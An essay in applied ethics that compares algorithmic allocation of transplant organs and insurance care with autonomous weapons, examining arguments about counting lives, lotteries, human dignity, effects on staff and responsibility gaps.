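Suppose that 100 patients a year die under an old rule and 80 under a new one. The new rule saves 60 of the 100, but 40 other people die who would have lived under the old rule. The change saves a net 20 lives a year, yet it is not obvious how a doctor could justify the change to one of the 40.

The philosopher John Taurek thought that the numbers alone would not justify the change. In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, he imagined having a drug that could save either five strangers, who each need a fifth of it, or a sixth person, David, who needs all of it. Taurek would toss a coin. He thought that adding up the five strangers' losses gives a total that no one suffers, because each person would lose only their own life.

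Derek Parfit replied that we count people because each of them matters equally. If one of the five were alone with David, a coin toss would be fair. If four more people need saving too, Taurek would still toss a coin, as if their lives made no difference. The same reply supports the new liver rule. The 40 can complain that they would have lived under the old rule, but if the service goes back to it, 60 people can complain that they would have lived under the new one.

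Taurek allowed an exception for resources that belong to everyone. If people have paid for a rescue service together, they may agree in advance to save the greater number, because that gives each of them a better chance of being saved. A national health service looks like a good example. A taxpayer who develops liver disease at 50 and loses out under the new rule could at least have accepted the rule when she was healthy. This is much harder to say to Meredith, who was born with serious genetic conditions. The rule never offered her the same prospects as everybody else, so even her ex ante complaint is strong.

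#### The case for a lottery

A lottery would give low scorers some chance of a liver. John Broome argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A whole liver can go to only one person, but a weighted lottery can give each person a chance in proportion to their claim.

If the two median patients from Edinburgh were competing for one liver, and their chances matched their gains, the older patient would have a 65 per cent chance and the younger one 35 per cent. The average gain would be:

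0.65 × 1,336 + 0.35 × 712 ≈ 1,118 days

Always choosing the older patient gains 1,336 days per liver within five years. The lottery gains about 220 fewer, a loss of about a sixth of the benefit. Over whole lifetimes, the lottery might gain more years than always choosing the older patient, because it would send more livers to young people.

The UK scheme already contains a lottery of sorts. Some patients have a "variant syndrome", such as unbearable itching, that can ruin someone's life without putting them in immediate danger. Their benefit from a transplant is hard to compare with other people's by counting days of survival. When a liver reaches the adult list, the software therefore picks one of two queues at random. It has a 90 per cent chance of picking the main queue and a 10 per cent chance of picking the variant queue, where the patient who has waited longest comes first. In the ninety-month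 review, exactly 10 per cent of livers (491 of 4,910) had gone to the variant queue first.

The service could reserve a share of livers for younger adults in the same way. A lottery among all patients would be harder to justify. If Leah won the draw against Ruth, Leah would receive a liver she could have waited for, and Ruth would die within weeks. Drawing lots makes most sense between patients in similar danger, because it would lead to few extra deaths.

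### A say in choosing the goal

A patient who would accept losing under a good rule can still object if nobody listened to the case against it. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the five-year limit would underestimate what young people gain. The limit stayed, even after the 2022 revision, and a 2024 paper by the scheme's developers discussed it as a limitation without mentioning its effect on the young. Narayanan and colleagues note that a lot of care went into the score and don't accuse the developers of bad faith. But patients who took part in the consultation never got a proper answer.

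The problem was easy to miss partly because public explanations of the score list the facts it uses, such as age and blood tests. Narayanan and colleagues argue that what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than which facts it uses. A patient who saw age on the list might reasonably guess that being young helped. Meredith learned otherwise from a web app that a surgeon and his team built to calculate the score. The app let anyone see how the score treated a particular patient, even without understanding the statistics.

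Narayanan and colleagues could accept a rule that maximises benefit if the public had chosen it democratically. They worry that such rules are adopted because benefit is easy to calculate, while no committee wants to decide how much a patient's drinking should count. This gives patients a complaint that no one can answer by citing death figures. If people disagree about whether to count deaths, years of life or years of illness, the score's good result on one of these measures does not settle which to use.

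However, public debate takes time, and patients die in the meantime. Narayanan and colleagues cite the redesign of kidney allocation in the United States, which gave the public a real say but took a decade, leaving a far worse system in place throughout. In the example with 100 and 80 deaths, each year of delay means 20 more deaths on average. The 60 people whom the new rule would have saved that year have a complaint against anyone who held it up without good reason.

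This is an argument for adopting a better rule quickly, but by the same reasoning officials must also correct it quickly. The liver service took about three years to fix the score for cancer patients after agreeing to look into it, which is hard to justify if urgency was the reason for introducing the system.

Pressure from patients can change allocation rules. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the same transplant service announced much higher priority for children who need hearts from adult donors. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and doctors and families had campaigned against the old rule. Some adults will now wait longer, and one of them may die as a result. These adults deserve the same hearing, although ill children usually get newspaper coverage more easily.

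An American correction went further and compensated people individually. Patients there start building up waiting time for a kidney when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. One widely used formula raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 per cent, so a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 counted as having about 21 and had to get sicker to qualify on that measure. The national transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022, then told hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists whom it had delayed and restore their lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 people had received credit, an average of about two years each. The formula had disadvantaged a whole group by a fixed percentage, yet hospitals could still work out how much time they owed each patient, though they could do nothing for those who had already died waiting.

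### The same defence for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons in much the same way as the transplant service defends its score. He points to a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers also shoot too early because they fear being killed. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target. Arkin doesn't expect such weapons to be perfect, but he argues that there might be a moral duty to use them if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Until then, he thinks a moratorium makes more sense than a permanent ban.

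Critics should accept part of Arkin's argument. If an army is going to attack a town anyway, and the weapon would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, refusing to use it means five more deaths on average. Some of the five killed by the weapon might have survived an attack by soldiers, just as 40 patients would have lived under the old liver rule. They have a complaint, but so would the people soldiers would have killed. The argument does not answer the dignity objection, which applies however few people the machine kills.

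The comparison fails if the weapon changes how often armies attack. The number of livers depends on donors, and a better score does not create more patients for surgeons to turn away. A weapon that makes attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker may lead to more of them. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and kill ten civilians in each, 1,000 civilians die. If the weapon kills five in each attack but the army carries out 300, 1,500 die. The length of Lavender's list gives some idea of how many more targets software can produce, though Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. Arkin's claim therefore has to be about total deaths, and counting deaths per attack would not establish it.

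When two dying patients need the same liver, one has to go without, and the surgeons made neither of them ill. That makes "every alternative is worse" a strong defence of the liver score. A commander, however, can decide not to attack, so a civilian can object to the attack itself. The army has to show that the attack was justified before it can defend the weapon by arguing that soldiers would have done more damage.

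An army also usually can't appeal to the kind of agreement that Taurek allowed. Everyone on a liver list might benefit from the rule that ranks them, and most will get a transplant, but civilians in an enemy town gain nothing from being near the target. They would have reason to prefer the more careful weapon if an attack were certain, but they would have a much better reason to prefer no attack.

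On most of these points, the insurer in the invented case is closer to the army than to the transplant service. No shortage of nursing beds forces it to end anyone's cover, so it could keep paying. Software may also let it end more stays early than its nurses would have had time to review. It could use the same defence as the transplant service only if its savings kept more than 20 other patients alive.

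## Does being scored by a machine wrong a person as being targeted by one does?

Christof Heyns raised the dignity objection in his 2013 report to the United Nations, where he asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if someone could prove that they save lives on average. If it is wrong, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them. A patient who misses out on a liver because of her score might similarly object that the hospital treated her as a number, even if she accepts that the scoring saves lives.

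According to Human Rights Watch (2025), autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets by relying on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Every allocation system does that too, so it can't be what sets weapons apart. Philosophers have offered at least four explanations of why it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, and these have different implications for hospitals and insurers.

### Four arguments from dignity

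The philosopher Peter Asaro and Heyns both hold that a human being must deliberate before anyone takes a life. The argument in Heyns (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a human being has considered whether it is necessary in that particular case.
2. The people who program or launch an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general, without knowing the circumstances in which it will fire.
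3. Killings by such weapons are therefore arbitrary, even when the target is a lawful one.

Heyns supports the first premise by analogy with the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that force judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge should be free to spare a particular defendant. Heyns also values mercy that no law requires. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down, as a weapon set to use all the force the law allows would have done.

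In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that soldiers should kill only for the right reasons, and that acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, which machines lack. One of their examples is a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of a group he hates. Even if he attacks only lawful targets, there seems to be something wrong with sending him. A machine would not kill out of hatred, but it also could not kill for the right reason, such as that its target is a threat. Purves and his co-authors think this inability counts heavily against autonomous weapons, though saving enough additional lives could outweigh it.

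Following Thomas Nagel, Robert Sparrow argues that respect between persons requires anyone who kills, even in war, to acknowledge the victim as a person and recognise what makes that person a legitimate target. If a weapon chooses the victim, nobody seems to have done this. But the weapon may just be a tool with which an officer kills, as Sparrow recognised. An officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't know whom it will hit either.

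Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. What counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings, which is why mutilating a corpse is a war crime even though the dead cannot suffer. He thinks most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that a soldier who enlists gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war and give up the same right in return. On their account, people can give up rights in this way only to someone who can have duties, and having duties requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it. They hold that a machine cannot understand this, however well it behaves, because it has no fear of death and no plans of its own.

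Soldiers have therefore never given machines permission to kill them. An officer also cannot pass his own permission on to a machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers is not allowed to send them to another firm. Skerker and his co-authors think an army that sent trained dogs or children to kill would wrong its enemies in the same way.

### Replies from ordinary warfare

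The defence analyst Paul Scharre finds these arguments bizarre. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an article in The Strategy Bridge, quotes him as saying that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". Its author, the retired army colonel Anthony Pfaff, answers that the complaint is about how someone decided to kill, not how the victim dies. That is a fair reading of Heyns and Sparrow, but Scharre could reply that armies have never decided most deaths individually.

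*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus 2022) compares killing by machine with mortar fire and high-altitude bombing. A soldier who fires a mortar towards enemy positions kills whoever happens to be there. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet without seeing anyone. If a machine violates a fighter's dignity by picking him rather than the two men beside him, it is hard to see why a mortar doesn't. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity or none does.

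Skerker and colleagues would disagree with this conclusion. They argue that a missile officer on a submarine still does the targeting and can grasp how serious it is. This difference is real but slight, since it depends on a capacity the officer may never use.

Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons remove something valuable: a person who can still refuse to fire. French gives an example in *War and Technology*. In Somalia in 1992, an American tank commander, Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks, and their turrets turned towards his troops. He sensed something was wrong and held his fire. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. French suspects that Campbell would have found it harder to wait if a computer had also flagged the tanks as urgent targets. Leveringhaus accepts, however, that saving enough lives could justify losing this chance to refuse.

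Campaigners against autonomous weapons disagree about how much to rely on dignity. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put dignity first among their arguments. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, thinks it unwise to depend on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and other weapons and technologies also violate dignity. Allocation software may be one of those technologies.

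### The same arguments applied to patients

Skerker and colleagues' argument does not apply to allocation. They argue that killing an enemy soldier may wrong nobody because soldiers permit enemy soldiers to kill them, but that this permission does not extend to machines. Patients have not given surgeons or anyone else permission to kill them, so no permission is lost when a liver score replaces a surgeon's decision.

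The accountant example does apply to insurers. If an insurer promises that clinicians will decide about a patient's care, as UnitedHealth did, and software decides instead, the insurer has passed on authority that the patient gave only to clinicians. But this wrong depends on the promise, so the insurer could avoid it next year by rewriting the policy.

The demand for right reasons seems to apply, since a tool like nH Predict can only compare a patient with earlier ones and so cannot end her cover on the grounds that she has recovered. However, Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. This reply is stronger in a hospital than on a battlefield, because a patient may have good reason to fear a doctor who despises drinkers or a clerk who dislikes foreigners. The people who chose the rule do have reasons, which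 can be good or bad whether a nurse or a computer applies it. A transplant service that adopts a formula to prevent deaths has a reason it can give to every patient, while an insurer that adopts one to get rid of expensive patients does not.

Sparrow's appeal to convention makes the answer depend on what people find degrading. Most people seem to accept that a formula sets their place on a transplant list, and would be far more offended if a surgeon gave a liver to a friend. They are less comfortable when a computer stops someone's income, and European law gives people some protection against purely automated decisions. On Sparrow's argument, using the same software could be respectful today and insulting in 20 years, or the reverse.

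Heyns's demand for deliberation carries over most easily from targeting to scoring. A score applies a general rule that somebody fixed before the patient arrived, much like a mandatory sentence. In his 2013 report, Heyns asks for human decisions wherever the choice is to take life or "to subject people to other grave consequences", and losing dialysis or a pension is grave. He also bases dignity on each person's entitlement to be treated according to their own full merits, which isn't specific to weapons.

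Heyns makes an exception for self-driving cars because their designers want them to avoid harm, whereas weapons exist to inflict it. The same exception would cover a score that ranks patients for liver transplants. But it is hard to reconcile with his argument that a death is arbitrary when nobody considered the particular case, because the designers' good intentions don't mean that anyone considered it.

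#### Would this condemn every waiting list?

Hospitals ranked patients by fixed rules long before machine learning. In the 1980s, surgeons in Pittsburgh gave kidney patients points for factors such as waiting time and tissue match, and the American transplant network adopted a version of their system in 1987. If every life-or-death decision needs fresh human deliberation, then these point systems were wrong too.

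In the early 1960s, a Seattle centre with too few dialysis machines had a committee, rather than a scoring system, choose who would get treatment. The seven members, most of them not doctors, considered each candidate individually, as Heyns would want. They discussed income, marriage, education and churchgoing, and tried to judge what each person was worth to the community. They probably showed the candidates they rejected no more respect than they would have by scoring them with a table of points.

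An impartial rule can express respect by not comparing people's worth. Pfaff borrows a stricter test from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. If a principle sometimes benefits someone and never disadvantages them, people who follow it can claim to act for that person's sake. Pfaff thinks precise autonomous weapons could pass this test by putting nobody at greater risk than human soldiers would.

Few changes to an allocation rule could pass a test that nobody be made worse off, because moving a liver from one patient to another always harms somebody's prospects. The case for a points system has to be more modest. Its managers give everyone the same reasons, and a patient can check the score for mistakes. Deciding in advance also helps in allocation, although Heyns counts it as a fault in weapons. A hospital that writes its ventilator plan before a pandemic leaves less room for an exhausted doctor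 to favour a patient who reminds her of her father.

A fixed rule leaves less room for mercy, but how mercy affects other people depends on the setting. Stigler could spare one crew without choosing another to shoot down. A surgeon who takes pity on someone near the bottom of the list and gives him a liver denies it to someone at the top, whom she may never meet. The rule protects that patient. When an insurer's nurse lets a frail man stay another week, the company loses some money and normally nobody else dies.

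The demand for human deliberation is therefore much more convincing for insurance and benefits than for organs. It also supports treating approvals and refusals differently. Software could approve care on its own, since a patient who gets what she needs doesn't need mercy, but every refusal would have to come from a person who was free to approve the care. UnitedHealth's process, as the company describes it, already works roughly this way, but it would satisfy Heyns only if the doctors who refuse care really consider each patient.

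### Wounded by one machine, ranked by another

Insurers differ from armies in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Battlefield triage allows a closer comparison, because the same army may use software both to sort its wounded and to select its targets.

Military medics' orders sometimes require them to leave a casualty untreated, which conflicts with their duty as carers. French doubts that handing these decisions to a triage system would spare them guilt, because a medic who follows a recommendation she disagrees with may blame herself for not overruling it. She also argues that it would be wrong to use a system that made fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underestimated one race's chances of survival.

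In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the In the Moment programme to develop software for decisions on which trusted experts disagree, with battlefield triage as the main example. Because such decisions have no agreed right answer to score the software against, DARPA planned a blind test. Triage professionals would look at a series of decisions without knowing whether a person or software had made them, and say which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

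Heyns would think this test measures the wrong thing. He argues that people would still see justice as something computers cannot dispense, even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's. His argument is much less persuasive for triage. If the professionals preferred the program and more of the wounded survived, few casualties would want a human to decide just to protect their dignity.

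Suppose an army's autonomous weapon wounds an enemy soldier. Half an hour later, the same army's medics reach him and 30 other casualties. Their software ranks him last for treatment, and he dies. Nobody deliberated about him either time. He was a lawful target when the weapon wounded him, but by the time the medics arrived he was out of the fight, and the Geneva Conventions entitled him to treatment in order of medical urgency, whichever side he was on.

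Skerker and colleagues' argument is an objection only to the attack. Heyns's argument seems to be an objection to both decisions, but the soldier could reasonably see them differently. Some of the other casualties are the medics' friends, so he has good reason to want a program that has no data on which uniform he wears. He has less reason if its designers trained it only on their own army's records, which may fit him badly. All anyone could say in favour of the weapon is that a human soldier might have shot him too, or might have aimed less carefully.

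The army, the victim and the lack of deliberation are the same in both cases, yet the attack seems harder to justify to the victim than the ranking. The difference appears to be each rule's purpose. The triage rule is meant to save the people it ranks, including him, even though it fails to, while the targeting rule is meant to defeat him. An insurer's tool that ends necessary care to save money is closer to the targeting rule in this respect, because it is not meant to help the patients it scores, although saving money does not require their deaths.

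### The effect on staff

Renic and Schwarz explain how systematic killing wears down the people who carry it out by drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets them leave the moral question to their superiors. Routinisation breaks the work into steps, so they think about procedure and rarely have to make a decision. Dehumanisation makes victims seem to fall outside ordinary morality.

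In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy bodies, and a medic later recalled "a real incentivizing of death". An intelligence source said that analysts in the American drone programme called the person under surveillance a "selector" and stopped using his name. Barack Obama said the machinery had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind everyone that "this isn't target practice". Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to make this worse, because operators will defer to systems they do not understand and may have only seconds to object.

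They add that such weapons are not morally close to genocide and that the problem is older than the technology. But their evidence consists mostly of campaigns that went badly wrong. It shows that Kelman's processes can accompany atrocities, but it can't show how much of the killing those processes caused without a comparison with similar units that fought less systematically.

The same processes could operate in an insurer's office. If managers tell staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of a prediction, as STAT reported happened at naviHealth, a coordinator can feel that someone else has already decided how long a patient should stay. She handles one step of each case and may come to see the patient as a number of days.

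Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not deliberate. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The officer who approved names from Lavender took longer, about 20 seconds. Cigna replied that the process covered common, fairly cheap procedures and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. In any case, a doctor who clicks through a batch of claims may still be as kind as before to the patients he meets.

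Research on automation has found something similar. French cites a study in which 40 per cent of pilots who received a computer's flight plan did little or no reasoning of their own when the situation was uncertain, and accepted the computer's mistakes. In another study, inexperienced doctors deferred to software more than senior ones did. These findings are evidence that people defer to machines, so a bad refusal can go uncorrected, but they don't show that people become more willing to harm others.

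No study seems to have tested whether processing refusals with software weakens staff's restraint. Robodebt provides one counterexample. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, still exercised her own judgement despite the routine, and in 2017 she wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. The scheme continued despite her warning.

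Kelman was also writing about people who know they are killing. In the invented insurance case, a coordinator who ends cover for 500 patients a year causes one extra death a year on average, and never finds out whose. Her work never feels like violence, so she may have no inhibition to overcome. If so, an insurer could keep up a deadly policy for years without its staff becoming callous.

Researchers could look for erosion by checking how often the same staff make exceptions for similar patients before and after they start using a tool. They would also have to track the people who leave, because if the most troubled coordinators resign, those who remain will seem more hardened on average even if none of them has changed.

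## Is anyone responsible for the deaths?

It is hard to blame a coordinator for a death if she never finds out whether her refusals killed anyone. She can say she followed the tool's prediction. The people who built the tool can say they never saw the patient, and the insurer's managers can say they left individual cases to their staff. If all three excuses are valid, no one is responsible for the death, and allocation has the same responsibility gap that critics see in autonomous weapons.

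### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the outcome.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. If it works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
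3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of the harm such a machine causes, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will improve, but it could not have predicted this failure. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a way to live with the responsibility gap.

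In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for its own reasons rather than because of a malfunction, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for this crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and in any case they built it to make its own choices. The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer.

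Sparrow thinks this is a reason not to use such weapons at all. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed. He was writing about future weapons, and thought those that existed at the time were still similar enough to artillery for the officer to be responsible.

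Little allocation software fits either description. The MELD formula does not adjust itself to the patients it ranks, and an insurer can test a fixed prediction model on thousands of old records before using it on anyone. Although such a model may be very hard to interpret, the insurer can still measure what it does.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people who worry about "the" responsibility gap are treating several problems as one. They distinguish four, shown here with examples from allocation.

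| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | An insurer's software learns to end care soonest for the frailest patients, and nobody could have known |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why her liver score is low |
| Public accountability | An official who must explain a decision in public and face the consequences | A welfare agency cannot say why its contractor's software stopped a payment |
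| Active responsibility | Someone who sees preventing harm as their job and is able to do it | Engineers check how well a tool predicts length of stay, but not what happens to patients afterwards |

Matthias and Sparrow were writing about culpability. The other responsibility gaps can arise even with a simple system that does not learn. The formula for liver scores is public, yet Sarah Meredith's doctors knew little about how it applied to her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on American states whose private contractors could not or would not explain failures in benefits software. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but the public learned the truth late because officials misled the Ombudsman.

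These three gaps are therefore at least as serious in allocation as in war, but they are easier to close. An agency can refuse to buy software that its supplier will not explain, and an insurer can make a named manager responsible for checking what happens to patients after their cover ends.

### Is the gap real, and would it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates any gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what a machine did back to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, nobody is a proper target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one, just as a landslide can kill a village without leaving a gap in responsibility.

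The second half of this dilemma moves too quickly. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. No one has to answer for the movements of the planets, so they leave no gap. But an insurer that promised a patient care owes her an explanation for ending it, and buying software does not remove that obligation.

Tigard also thinks existing moral practices can cope with opaque machines, partly because people often can't explain their own decisions either. *Find the Gap* agrees that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, yet still manage to hold one another responsible. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) replies that it is hard to ensure that measures against a network's designers track the harm the network itself did. This makes it difficult to blame an engineer for one strange output, but it is less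 of a problem for the complaint that the insurer never tested the tool.

The philosopher Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be bad, even if one existed. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) raises the same question and notes that people often want to blame and punish someone after a harm, though this doesn't show that anyone is to blame. A better answer is that people who expect no blame will take less care, but fines and inspections might keep them careful without anyone deserving blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that some gaps are tolerable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this as long as engineers keep the risks as low as is feasible, both in total and for each person.

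That standard could excuse a hospital that uses a well-tested triage score, but it would not excuse the insurer in the invented case, which could have reduced the risk by paying for more care.

#### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility, not too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive away. He owes the parents an account of what happened. On Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. With AI, this will usually include many people, such as engineers, testers, executives, regulators and users.

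The victims can't call all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener proposes that some of these people volunteer to take responsibility. Doing so gives others permission to hold them answerable, so singling them out is no longer unfair, but it doesn't make them guilty of anything.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A program that is more accurate than he is classifies it as benign, and he defers to it because he has disagreed with it before and been wrong. This time the program is mistaken, and the patient dies. Lang et al. argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and software companies should each voluntarily accept part of the responsibility, although none of them is strictly to blame. Otherwise the patient's family might have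 no claim on anybody.

This seems right for the radiologist, who deferred to the program because he thought it was better for his patient. It applies much less well to an insurance executive who shortens patients' care to save money, knowing that some of them will die. She is already responsible, whether or not she volunteers to be. If she shares that responsibility with the software company and the nurses, she may end up with less of it than she deserves.

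#### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate has stalled because it repeats an older one. On one view, certain facts about people, such as what they knew and controlled, make them responsible, and blame is correct only if it fits those facts. On the other view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, our practices of resenting, thanking and forgiving one another come first, and being responsible means being a fitting target of those practices.

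The older dispute explains a pattern that Oimann and Tollon found in the recent literature. Everyone in their sample who believes in the gap takes the first view, because a machine can remove people's knowledge and control, while practices can adapt to the machine. Those who deny the gap come from both camps. Some think people still have enough knowledge and control, and others expect the practices to change.

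If practices come first, evidence about whom people blame is useful. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies of harmful algorithmic decisions with 1,153 participants. People blamed both the developers and the users of a system heavily. Unfair decisions mainly increased blame on developers, while more harmful ones mainly increased blame on users. Neither unfairness nor greater harm much affected how far people blamed the machine, which depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all. Those who did blamed it about as much as the humans.

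The last finding is the least secure. In the third study, Lima and colleagues tried and failed to change how autonomous the machine seemed, so they relied on participants' written reasons. Participants were also judging described cases. Someone whose mother has died, or someone who hears only that a policy killed 20 unknown people, may react differently.

Still, the results offer no sign that people stop blaming humans when software is involved. Those who think our practices of blame determine who is responsible can take this as evidence against a responsibility gap. But if responsibility depends first on knowledge and control, the participants may have been wrong. Oimann and Tollon note that young children would not become responsible for their actions just because most people started to blame them.

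### Four people and 20 deaths

Two older problems are easy to confuse with a gap in responsibility that a machine creates. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of "many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. For example, after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, which was running the tests.

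Suppose four people helped end care for the 10,000 patients in the insurance case. An engineer at the software vendor built the tool and wrote in its manual that it predicts the average stay of similar patients, not when a particular patient can safely leave. An executive at the insurer ordered staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. One of 20 reviewers signed 500 of the refusals. A regulator approved the insurer's procedures after reading that a clinician makes every decision.

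Who is responsible depends on further details. In one version of the story, the relevant knowledge is divided among several people. The engineer knows how often the tool is wrong, the executive knows how much money meeting the target will save, the reviewer has noticed that some of the patients are frail, and the regulator knows only the written procedures. None of them has worked out that 20 people will die. This is a problem of many hands, and the tool does little to create it. Responsibility would be just as hard to assign if the insurer replaced the tool with a printed table of average stays.

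Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If he is right, none of the four can claim a smaller share of the blame just because the others were involved. The families would still have reason to question the executive first, because without her target the tool would only have been a guide, and she was in the best position to ask the others what they knew.

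In a second version, a newspaper reports one of the deaths, and the insurer dismisses the reviewer for failing to overrule the tool. She was formally allowed to approve more care, but she had ten minutes for each file, and the insurer cut her pay if too many of her patients stayed beyond the predicted day. She is in a moral crumple zone, because many people blame her even though she had the least control.

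A rule that a human reviewer must sign every refusal can make this worse if the reviewer can be blamed but lacks the time, information or freedom to disagree. Such a reviewer would still deserve some blame, though far less than the executive, if she saw that patients were in danger and kept quiet. Colleen Taylor had no power to stop Robodebt, but she warned the head of her department.

Patients, too, can be blamed for an automated system's decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that explanations can make the people affected by a decision seem to have more control than they do, and that a system's designers could exploit this. Suppose a patient reads in a letter that her cover ended because she missed two therapy sessions. This explanation implies that she could have kept her cover by attending,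 even if she was too ill to get out of bed.

In a third version, the software learns to save money by ending care soonest for the patients most likely to die. The engineer did not expect this and the reviewer cannot see it. Here the machine does affect who is responsible, because with a printed table somebody would have had to write down that the frailest patients should leave first, and that person would be responsible.

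Even so, the culpability gap covers only the deaths that happen before anyone could reasonably have discovered the pattern. According to Lang and colleagues, ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. The insurer can use thousands of old records to compare how the tool treats frail and robust patients, and it can repeat the check every month. If it never checks, it is responsible for the deaths that result from any pattern it would have found.

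### Foreseeing a number but not a name

In a fourth version, the executive asks the insurer's statisticians what effect her target will have, and they forecast 20 extra deaths. She goes ahead. No one, including her, can name any of the people who will die as a result.

Matthias anticipated a case like this and dismissed it in a footnote. He wrote that a statistical fact, such as that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best, does not rule out errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This is plausible for the stranded executive in the office tower, because the manufacturer knew that some passengers would have a long wait, but not that this one would miss an important meeting.

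It is much less plausible for deaths. Suppose that a food company learns that one in every 500 tins in a batch contains a deadly toxin, and sells all 10,000 tins anyway. It expects 20 customers to die. Nobody would excuse the company just because it did not know which tins were poisoned or who would buy them. The executive likewise knew that people would die, though not which ones, and she had control because she could have dropped the target. She therefore meets both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility, even if nobody understands how the software works.

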